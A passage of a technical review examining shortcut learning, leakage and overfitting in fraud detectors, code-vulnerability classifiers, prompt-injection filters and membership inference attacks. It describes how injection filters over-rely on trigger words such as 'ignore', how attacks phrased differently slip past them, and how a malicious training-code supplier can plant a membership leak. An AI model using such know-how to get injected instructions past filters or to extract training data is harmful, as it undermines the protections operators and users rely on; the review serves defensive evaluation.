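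Reweighting also can't help with the small charges in the example above. If investigators never check a type of payment, there are no labelled cases to give extra weight to. To get some, they would have to check a few payments that look harmless. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because each such check leaves a high-risk payment unexamined. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless describes a similar system that includes a step for choosing which payments to label.

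The experiment probably understates the problem. Its test labels came from the same process of investigation and dispute, so a fraud that nobody reported is labelled genuine in the test data too.

### What the public datasets contain

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues released part of their 2013 data, which became a standard benchmark. It covers 284,807 card payments over two days, 492 of them fraudulent. To anonymise the data, they replaced all the original features except time and amount with 28 principal components (V1 to V28), which are mathematical combinations of those features.

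This makes the dataset almost useless for studying shortcuts. If a classifier relies heavily on V14, a researcher can't tell whether V14 reflects the fraud itself or an accident of the data, or whether a fraudster could change it. Two days of data are also too few to study the effect of labels that arrive weeks later. A random fifth of the data set aside for testing will contain about 98 frauds, so a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, which could be larger than many reported improvements.

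Synthetic datasets avoid the privacy problem. PaySim, for example, simulates mobile payments and gives its features meaningful names. But a simulator generates fraud from rules its designers wrote, and a detector may learn those rules instead of the patterns of real fraud. In one *Argo-Bench* task, the 98 storefronts to be searched were exactly those where the simulator had inserted refunds. Because this made the search easier, *Argo-Bench* doesn't present successful runs as evidence that the approach would work on real fraud.

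In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) based their Bank Account Fraud suite on real applications for online bank accounts. They added noise to the data and trained a generative model to produce similar artificial records. The suite has six datasets, each with a million applications over eight months and 30 features. All six come from the same generative model, but the researchers deliberately varied the differences between applicants over 50 and younger ones from one dataset to another.

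| Dataset | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, over 50 and younger | Other built-in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 1.8% and 0.9% | None added |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% and 1.1% | None added |
| Variant II | 50% | 1.9% and 0.4% | None added |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | Two extra features make fraud easier to recognise among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% | 1.7% and 0.3% | Both rates become 1.5% in the last two months |
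| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | The extra features help for six months, then stop helping |

Variant V in effect tests for shortcuts. A model trained on the first six months learns to use the extra features, which no longer help in the two test months. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM on each dataset and measured recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. Recall was much lower on Variant V than on Variant III, and the best models on the base dataset were not necessarily the best on the variants. The researchers compare Variant V to fraudsters changing their behaviour to escape detection, but the change in Variant V follows a fixed schedule and doesn't respond to the model.

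The suite also has selective labels, because the bank learned the outcome only for applicants it accepted. Jesus and colleagues say the bank did minimal initial screening, using legal checks and basic eligibility rules such as a minimum age of 18.

On the base dataset, the best-performing models flagged legitimate applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. The researchers suggest that fraudsters may prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them more credit. If a detector has learned to treat age as a warning sign, an impostor could steal a younger person's identity and accept a smaller credit line. A bank that simply flagged fewer older applicants to reduce complaints would make impersonating them easier. The researchers did not test either possibility.

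### Oversampling before the split

Because fraud is so rare, researchers often add artificial frauds to balance the classes before training. SMOTE, a widely used method, creates each one by blending two real frauds with similar features:

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + δ(*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a real fraud, *x*ₖ is one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds, and δ is a random number between 0 and 1. If *x*ᵢ involves €100, *x*ₖ involves €140 and δ is 0.25, the new fraud involves €110.

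Blending fraud records to balance a dataset is legitimate if researchers first set the test data aside and then blend only the training frauds. If they balance the data before splitting it, a €100 fraud may end up in the test set while a €110 blend made from it goes into the training set, so the model learns from a near-copy of a test case. Simple duplication is worse because it can put identical records in both sets.

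In the European card data, balancing the classes requires 283,823 artificial frauds, or about 577 for each real one. With five neighbours per fraud, a common setting, these all lie on at most 2,460 lines between pairs of real frauds, an average of at least 115 per line. After a random 80/20 split, an artificial fraud in the test set will typically have about 90 others on the same line in the training set.

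In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) reviewed 20 published methods for detecting card fraud. For about half, they found or suspected that the researchers had balanced the data before splitting it. Some of these judgments are uncertain because the original papers don't state the order of the steps.

Hayat and Magnier then deliberately made the mistake while training very small neural networks on the European data. A network with no hidden layer had 93.9% recall and 97.6% precision. Adding a hidden layer of 16 neurons raised recall to 99.9% and precision to 99.2%. They conclude that leakage matters more than a sophisticated design.

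These scores are clearly misleading, but the experiment doesn't show how much leakage inflated them, because it has no run with a correct split for comparison. A network without a hidden layer has little capacity to memorise individual cases, so much of its recall may be genuine. Its high precision partly reflects the balanced test set, where half the cases are fraudulent. At the real fraud rate of 0.17%, the larger network's precision would be only about 18%, even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

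This leakage gives a fraudster nothing to exploit, but a bank might choose a weak detector because of its score.

### Testing evasion on banking detectors

In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and confirmed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks were feasible. A later paper by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, measured how much fraud would get past six detectors, including Banksealer, a system in use at the bank that supplied the data.

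The simulated attacker had stolen a customer's login, perhaps with malware, and could see a month of past transfers. In the black-box version, the attacker trained a substitute detector on an older dataset of transactions. The attacker could freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer. A program proposed times just inside or outside the periods over which detectors commonly add up a customer's activity, such as an hour or a week. The attacker then sent only the transfers that the substitute classified as legitimate.

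The table compares the share of these transfers that passed with each detector's miss rate on ordinary simulated frauds in an earlier validation test.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Adapted transfers of €2,500 that passed | Adapted transfers of €15,000 that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 62% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 6.4% | 80% | 87% |
| Anomaly detector and random forest | 10.3% | 54% | 84% |
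| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 88% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 98% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 75% |

The comparison is rough because the two tests used different mixes of fraud. Even so, evasion made a large difference to the random forest, which had missed few ordinary frauds, but no clear difference to Banksealer, which had already missed most of them. The researchers had tuned the other detectors to the simulated frauds but left Banksealer with the bank's own settings.

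Access to the bank's actual training data did not help the attacker much. Against the random forest, 57% to 59% of transfers passed, slightly fewer than without the data. An attacker with a full copy of the detector could evade it every time, but only because the attacker could use the copy to check in advance which transfers would pass. The study's abstract gives a range of 60% to 100% for all the attacks, although the detailed results go as low as 45%.

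Although a high share of the attacker's transfers passed, the random forest flagged at least one transfer for 93% of victims in the €2,500 scenario and 68% in the €15,000 scenario. In the second scenario, the attacker still took about €8.1 million of a planned €24 million from 320 victims. Carminati and colleagues considered the attack hard to carry out in practice, because banks guard their data closely and the attacker risks prosecution.

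The bank supplied only legitimate transactions, so all the frauds in the study were artificial. The researchers designed them with the help of banking experts and used them to train the detectors that needed labelled examples. Those detectors may have learned the researchers' fraud patterns, so some transfers may have passed simply because their timing was unfamiliar. The experiment demonstrates evasion under laboratory conditions, but it doesn't show that selective labels or any other particular bias caused it.

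*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) applies methods that fool image classifiers to fraud detection, where each case is a row of values. As with malware, an attacker can't edit a detector's features directly. Carminati and colleagues note that a bank's features include totals and averages over past transactions, so there may be no bank transfer that produces the altered row. They therefore tested these methods by assuming an insider who could edit the rows directly. The best gradient-based method succeeded 99.3% of the time against the model it was designed for, but only 16.1% of its altered rows fooled another model.

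### How fraudsters respond to a rejection

Fraudsters can learn about a detector by trying to pay. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines 2,880 annotator-labelled payment histories, including cases of evasion and legitimate histories that resemble them. Its model placed 374 histories, most of them involving evasion, in a distinct group. In this group, the typical gap between a rejection and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in the other histories, and 95.6% of the retries were at the same merchant. In one history, the person switched cards after the first rejection and changed both card and device after the second.

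A fraudster learns immediately that a payment was rejected, but the bank may never learn whether rejecting it was right. The retry figures describe how people retried but don't measure how often they succeeded, and a legitimate customer may also try another card. *TRIDENT-Seq* also describes "account warming", in which fraudsters build a routine-looking history before misusing an account. This would exploit a detector that had learned to trust established customers.

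Secrecy at banks leaves large gaps in the evidence. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors and names confidentiality as a significant obstacle to sharing results. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not disclose any of their partner's blocking rules and had to make up an example. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell which payments are missing from the data. None of the studies described here measures how much fraud a live system misses because of its own labels.

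## Do detectors built on language models learn shortcuts too?

Before a language model becomes a detector, its developers train it on a vast body of text and code, a stage called pretraining. A fraud or malware classifier, by contrast, usually learns only from its labelled examples.

Engineers can turn a language model into a detector by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples, or by training a small classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Both methods depend on a labelled dataset and can pick up its biases. Engineers can also prompt the model by describing the task and asking for a verdict. This avoids the labelled dataset, but the model may still have biases from its earlier training.

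### VulDeePecker

Vulnerability detectors look for code that an attacker could exploit. VulDeePecker, an early neural network for this task, processes code as a sequence of tokens (words, numbers and symbols). Arp and colleagues examined 39,757 code snippets from its dataset, 26% of which were labeled as mishandling a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets, as were 96 of 100 buffers of size 1,024.

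These sizes are potential shortcuts, but they can't explain much of VulDeePecker's score. The three most skewed sizes occurred only 242 times in total. VulDeePecker also replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT1" before passing the code to the network, so the network never receives the sizes. The placeholders were still among the tokens that most influenced its predictions, along with brackets and commas, which appear in all kinds of code. Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relied on combinations of such artefacts.

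A comparison with a simpler model supports this. A linear classifier that was 18 times smaller than VulDeePecker and used only runs of three tokens reached a recall of 0.963, against VulDeePecker's 0.818 at the same false-positive rate of 2.9%. A good score on this dataset therefore doesn't require following the code from one line to the next. VulDeePecker also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. This sometimes removes the information needed to tell whether data will fit into a buffer, so a correct verdict on such a snippet must be based on something other than the flaw.

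### PrimeVul

Later researchers fine-tuned language models on larger collections of real code. Most of these collections get their labels from commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program. If a commit fixes a security flaw, the earlier version of every function it changed is labeled vulnerable. But programmers often make unrelated changes in the same commit. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier estimate that only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a popular dataset, were correct. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of functions in its training set.

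The team's own dataset, PrimeVul, contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. A function counts as vulnerable only if a security commit changed that function alone, or if the public vulnerability database points to it. The team removed duplicates, trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%. The table shows results for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

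| Training data | Test data | F1 | Flaws missed at a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% |

The experiment doesn't separate the several causes of the large drop in F1. PrimeVul has better labels, no duplicates and newer test code, but it also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which by itself lowers F1. The measure in the last column doesn't depend on how common flaws are, and it shows a smaller decline in performance. Even on BigVul, StarCoder2 missed more than two thirds of the flaws when it had to keep false alarms low.

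Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. A model gets credit only if it flags the first and labels the second as safe. In 2024, GPT-4 did both for 12.94% of pairs when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, compared with 22.70% for random guessing.

### Edits that don't change what the code does

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged could alter the predictions of six language models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. They used two datasets and 11 kinds of edit, such as renaming a function, adding a comment or inserting code that never runs.

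The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points on one dataset, CodeXGLUE, and F1 by 4.3 points on the other. The loss on CodeXGLUE matters because the best models were only about 70% accurate there, and calling every function safe would give 54%. Training on code with the same kind of edit recovered 69% of the lost accuracy and 66% of the lost F1. Training on a different kind increased the average losses by 30.2% for accuracy and 77.5% for F1. The models had apparently adapted to particular edits without learning to ignore irrelevant changes in general.

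These edits would take an attacker almost no effort. Someone trying to slip a flaw into an open-source project can rename a function or add a comment without affecting the flaw. The attacker could also choose the most effective edit for each function, which would cause more errors than the average suggests. However, some of the drop in accuracy comes from safe functions that the models newly flagged, and those errors don't help an attacker hide a flaw.

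Risse and Böhme also built a set of about 13,100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from CodeXGLUE. On these pairs, the models trained on ordinary data did worse than random guessing on average. This result is hard to interpret because some functions labeled vulnerable may be safe, in which case a model is right to give both versions the same verdict. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of CodeXGLUE's "vulnerable" functions and confirmed 68, whereas Ding and colleagues confirmed only 24% of a sample of 50. Ding and colleagues' figure is probably lower partly because they rejected functions whose flaw was spread across several others.

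A function's code alone often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. A function that copies data without checking its length may be harmless if every caller checks the length first. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that nine in ten papers from the preceding five years asked models to judge single functions, although in almost all cases nobody could tell whether the function was vulnerable without seeing how the rest of the program used it. Some models don't receive the whole function. According to *Chasing Shadows*, 64.9% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, the most that many of the models in earlier studies could process at once. A high score under these conditions suggests that a model is using clues unrelated to the vulnerability.

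### How models from 2025 and 2026 perform

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave newer models the same kind of paired test. They asked each model about each function three times and used the majority verdict. The models judged between 7% (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder) and 18% (Grok 4.3) of 200 PrimeVul pairs correctly, with GPT-5.2 at 8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 9%. The margins of error are about 5 points, so these scores show no clear improvement over GPT-4's in 2024, although the two studies used different prompts and samples.

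The next table gives results for some of the models on 1,000 pairs from several sources.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

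GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but nearly the lowest share of correct pairs. A program that flagged every function would get an F1 of 0.67 on these pairs, and GPT-5.2 gets almost the same score because it flagged both versions in most pairs.

The share of correct pairs can also mislead. A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability. A coin flip therefore gets 25% of pairs right, more than Claude Opus 4.8, but also reverses 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract reversed pairs from correct ones, which gives the coin flip a score of zero and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 15.8 points. Claude rarely gave the two versions different verdicts, but when it did, it was right about 90% of the time.

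Of the 68 models in the study, 37 had scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 64 of the models, the two verdicts in a pair matched more often than they would have if the model had judged each function independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the models' verdicts depend on the text that both versions share rather than on the repair.

Missing context may explain some of these identical verdicts, but not all of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of six smaller open models and used it to pick which version in each pair was more likely to be vulnerable. It was right for 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts ranked only 50% to 57% of pairs correctly. The functions therefore contained some usable information. But the classifier's signal tracks code that repairs add, so it may have learned to recognise repaired functions rather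 than vulnerable ones.

None of these models had access to the rest of the program or could run the code, so the scores don't measure what an AI agent can find with access to a whole project. The scores also don't demonstrate an attack, because nobody in this experiment tried to hide a flaw.

### Trigger words in prompt filters

Companies often place a filter in front of an AI assistant to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will process. Many known attacks tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions. A filter trained on such examples may learn the word "ignore" as a shortcut. It will then block harmless requests containing the word and may let through an attack phrased differently.

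In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) test for the first of these errors with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences on which any alarm is false. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the sentences, using one, two or three of these words in each, and people checked them.

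| Filter | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

ProtectAIv2 shows the bias most clearly, because it handled other harmless text fairly well but blocked 43% of the NotInject sentences. In one example, it put most of its weight on the word "ignore" in a question about ignoring a warning in some code. PromptGuard and Deepset also did badly on NotInject, but they blocked most harmless text in general, so trigger words are only part of their problem. LlamaGuard3 did almost perfectly on NotInject, but this is less impressive because it also let through most attacks.

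ProtectAIv2 missed about half of the attacks, which is consistent with it relying on trigger words. But Li and Liu didn't separate attacks with these words from those without, so their figures don't show why the filter missed so many.

They then trained their own filter, InjecGuard, in a way that tested the explanation more directly. They gave an initial version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. This suggests that the filter didn't need the trigger words to recognise most attacks. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, so some of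 the improvement may come from their shared style.

Newer filters raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite was the worst affected, blocking 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama-Guard 4 blocked none of the sentences with one trigger word and 2.65% of those with three. These results cover only harmless text, so they don't show how many attacks the filters would miss.

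### Holding out a whole dataset

NotInject tests for one known shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity looked for others by training filters on several datasets and testing them on one left out of training. Fomin collected 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main filter was a linear classifier trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

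The filter's AUC was 0.996 in an ordinary test, where the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance that the filter would rank a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A filter can classify a prompt from one of these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Shortcuts also appeared in datasets containing both classes, with an average gap of 12.5 points across five of them.

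To find the features responsible, Fomin checked whether their weights depended on a particular dataset. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ(−*i*) is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the retention score is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ *w*ⱼ(−*i*) / *w*ⱼ

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier but 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

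Some of the decline may have other causes. Holding out a dataset can remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, so the filter may fail because it has never seen anything similar. Fomin also combined scores from separately trained classifiers, and differences in their scales can lower AUC. Still, accuracy on individual datasets fell too, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six that came with their own test sets. Fomin measured errors on unfamiliar prompts, not on prompts adapted to fool the filter.

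### When pretraining data contains the test

Contamination is a form of leakage in which a model's pretraining data includes test items. Held-out examples normally reveal overfitting because the model hasn't seen them before. If the model saw them during pretraining, the test results can fail to show the generalization gap. Researchers often can't check for contamination because many developers no longer disclose their training data.

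*Chasing Shadows* reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, much as Arp and colleagues had reviewed thirty papers on older methods. It found definite, partial or likely leakage in 47 of the 72. The 27 "likely" cases include papers whose test data was public before the model's training ended, which makes contamination plausible but doesn't prove it. It also flagged 22 papers for reliance on unrelated features, most of them as likely cases, and only two discussed the problem.

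To measure the effect of leakage, the researchers fine-tuned a small code model, CodeT5+, on three vulnerability datasets and added test examples to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Most pretraining contamination would probably have a weaker effect, because the model in this experiment saw the leaked functions with their labels over ten rounds of training, while a pretraining corpus may contain a function without any indication that it is vulnerable.

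The researchers then looked for signs that seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had memorised PrimeVul. They gave each model the first half of 100 functions and 100 commit messages and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. *Chasing Shadows* treats this as strong evidence against leakage. It is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model may learn something useful from a text without being able to reproduce it.

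The study also shows that results for one version of a model may not apply to another. On the same hate-speech detection task, three versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 had recalls of 82%, 41% and 62%. Yet 62 of the 72 papers did not identify all of their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work.

### Does broad pretraining help?

A language model pretrained on varied text should rely less on accidental patterns in a small labelled dataset, because it has already been trained on many harmless sentences containing words such as "ignore". GPT-4o's results on NotInject support this. Li and Liu prompted the model without training it further, and it caught more attacks than ProtectAIv2 or LakeraGuard while allowing most of the harmless sentences through.

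Training a detector on narrow data can remove the advantage. Fomin's filters used activations from broadly pretrained models and still learned to recognise datasets. Ding and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul lowered its share of correct pairs from 6.21% with prompting alone to 1.24%. They attribute the drop partly to the training set, which had three benign functions for every vulnerable one and pushed the model towards calling everything benign.

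Prompting a model instead of training it on a dataset avoids those shortcuts, but its answers can still be wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't train any of their models on the test datasets, and most still gave the same answer for a flawed function and its repaired version. Extra training on security material didn't fix this. When pairs labelled backwards were subtracted from pairs labelled correctly, seven models with such training scored between −3 and +4 points, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 9.5.

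Latency also limits how widely operators can use large prompted models as filters. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds per prompt and InjecGuard about 15 milliseconds. Operators who must check every message before an assistant responds therefore have a strong reason to choose a small filter trained on a labelled dataset.

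## What does overfitting give an attacker?

An overfitted detector scores its training examples more accurately or more confidently than new ones. An attacker who can submit cases to it may be able to use this difference to learn what was in its training data. Overfitting might also make a detector easier to evade, though researchers have less evidence for this.

### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the first membership inference attack on machine-learning classifiers. The attacker can only query the target model and tests a record in four steps:

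1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains several "shadow models" on random parts of it.
2. The attacker runs each shadow model on records from its own training set and on other records, and saves the outputs.
3. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell these two groups of outputs apart.
4. The attacker submits the record to the target model and gives the target's output to the second classifier.

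The attacker knows which records each shadow model learned from, so the second classifier has correct labels. Shokri and colleagues showed that models built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's could be vulnerable. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records. In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Salem, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the attack's main assumptions, which were that the attacker trains several shadow models, knows the target's design and has data from the same distribution as the target's training data.

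### The link to the generalization gap

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) connected membership inference mathematically to overfitting. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker's advantage is the share of training records they call members minus the share of fresh records they call members. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0.

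Suppose the loss ℓ on any record lies between 0 and *B*. A simple attacker calculates the target's loss on the record and answers "not a member" with probability ℓ/*B*. Fresh records have a higher average loss than training records, so they get this answer more often, and the difference is

advantage = (average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / *B*

The numerator is the generalization gap. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one, *B* is 1, and the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. For a detector with a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 90%, the advantage is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09.

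An attacker could do little with this advantage alone. The attack correctly identifies 99% of members but also wrongly labels 90% of non-members as members. If half of the candidate records were members, the attacker would be right 54.5% of the time. If only 1% were members, about 1.1% of the records labeled as members would be members. Yeom and colleagues' result proves that an overfitted classifier leaks some information, but not that anyone can confidently identify a particular record as a member.

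### The likelihood-ratio attack

An attack's average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat. The paper therefore measures the share of training-set members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

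The simple attack based on loss fails this test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was about 60% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it classified as members most confidently, it was right only 48% of the time. A low loss may just mean that an image is easy to classify.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, called LiRA, takes each record's difficulty into account. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. For each one, the attacker notes the confidence *p* that it assigns to the record's correct label and converts it to

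φ(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This conversion makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it, then calculates

Λ = (density of the target's φ under the "with" curve) / (density under the "without" curve)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

For example, suppose a fraud detector is 99.3% confident in the correct label for an unusual payment, so φ is about 5. Shadow models trained with this payment have an average φ of 6, and those trained without it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an ordinary payment, the averages might be 5.1 and 5, so the same 99.3% confidence would give a Λ very close to 1, and the attacker would learn nothing about membership.

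At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10. Shokri and colleagues' attack identified 0.3% and the simple loss attack identified none, although their average accuracies (59.6% and 59.4%) were not far below LiRA's 63.8%. An earlier attack that made confident guesses only about outliers had an average accuracy of 53.5% but identified 2.2% of members.

LiRA needs far more computation than the loss attack. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, which would take roughly 26 hours to train one after another at about six minutes each. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target.

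### Leaks without a large gap

An attacker can identify some of the files a detector was trained on even if its generalization gap is small. Suppose the detector has 100,000 training files and has memorized 100 that it would misclassify if they had not been in the training set. These files add only 0.1 percentage points to the gap, but an attacker might be able to identify every one as a training file. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than models trained on the larger ImageNet collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models had a gap of 10 percentage points and the ImageNet models had a gap of 35. Both had a training accuracy of 100%, with test accuracies of 90% and 65% respectively.

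Yeom and colleagues also proved that someone who controls the training program can make a model reveal which records it was trained on, while barely changing its ordinary behaviour. The program uses secret keys to turn each training record into several disguised queries, each with its own secret answer, and trains the model to give those answers. An attacker with the keys can test a record by sending its disguised queries and checking the replies. If the record was not in the training set and the detector returns only "malicious" or "benign", each reply has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the secret answer, so the chance of ten matches in a row is about 0.1%.

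*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2024) demonstrates a practical attack in which a malicious supplier provides training code and can later query the finished model. On average, the attacker identified over 99% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the models lost less than 1% of their accuracy. Common privacy audits did not detect the leak, because only secret samples known to the attacker revealed it. Security teams that download training code face this risk no matter how carefully they prevent overfitting.

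### What a leak would reveal about a detector

An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data only if they already have the record. What they learn from finding it there depends on how the defender chose the data. If a bank trains on all its customers' payments, a match may only confirm that someone is a customer. If it trains only on data from cards that investigators checked, as in one of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' classifiers, a match would suggest that the bank had investigated the card.

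If an intrusion detector was trained on a company's internal traffic, an attacker who infers that a flow record was in the training data could confirm that a particular connection took place. But flow records contain few details, and two unrelated connections may produce almost the same record. For a malware detector, inferring that a file was in the training data would indicate that the defender already has a copy. An alarm doesn't prove this, since detectors also flag files that weren't in their training data. A spying group would want to know whether a defender had obtained its custom tool. Most criminals care only whether the detector flags their file, and they can often test that directly.

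Attackers may also learn about the training data as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes how an attacker could infer properties of the defender's environment by querying a malware classifier trained on records of programs run there. A malware author who knew these properties could try to write a program that behaves harmlessly in that environment. This information comes from features shared by the entire dataset, so the attack does not require the classifier to memorise individual files.

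Returning only a verdict instead of a score does not fully protect a detector. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) explains that an attacker can change an input until the predicted label flips and treat a large required change as a sign that the input was in the training data. Li and Zhang studied this kind of leak in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. This leak would be harder to exploit in a bank's fraud detector, where each query is a payment attempt and most features can't be adjusted freely.

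Fraud detectors may be retrained every day, and such frequent retraining may help an attacker. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* that successive versions of a model provide more information than a single version. Na, Kim and Shin (2023) found in *Witnessing Erosion of Membership Inference Defenses* that changing data can also weaken defences against membership-inference attacks.

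Researchers have begun to test security models specifically. *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems* extends FREIDA, a tool for evaluating intrusion detectors, with tests for membership inference and model copying. But most detailed measurements still come from image classifiers.

### How well the attacks work in practice

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA on models whose developers had taken ordinary steps to reduce overfitting. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100, a set of 197,324 purchase records. "Loss ratio" is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The last column is calculated from the measured rates, assuming that 1% of the attacker's candidates are members.

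| Model | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members identified at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 22% |
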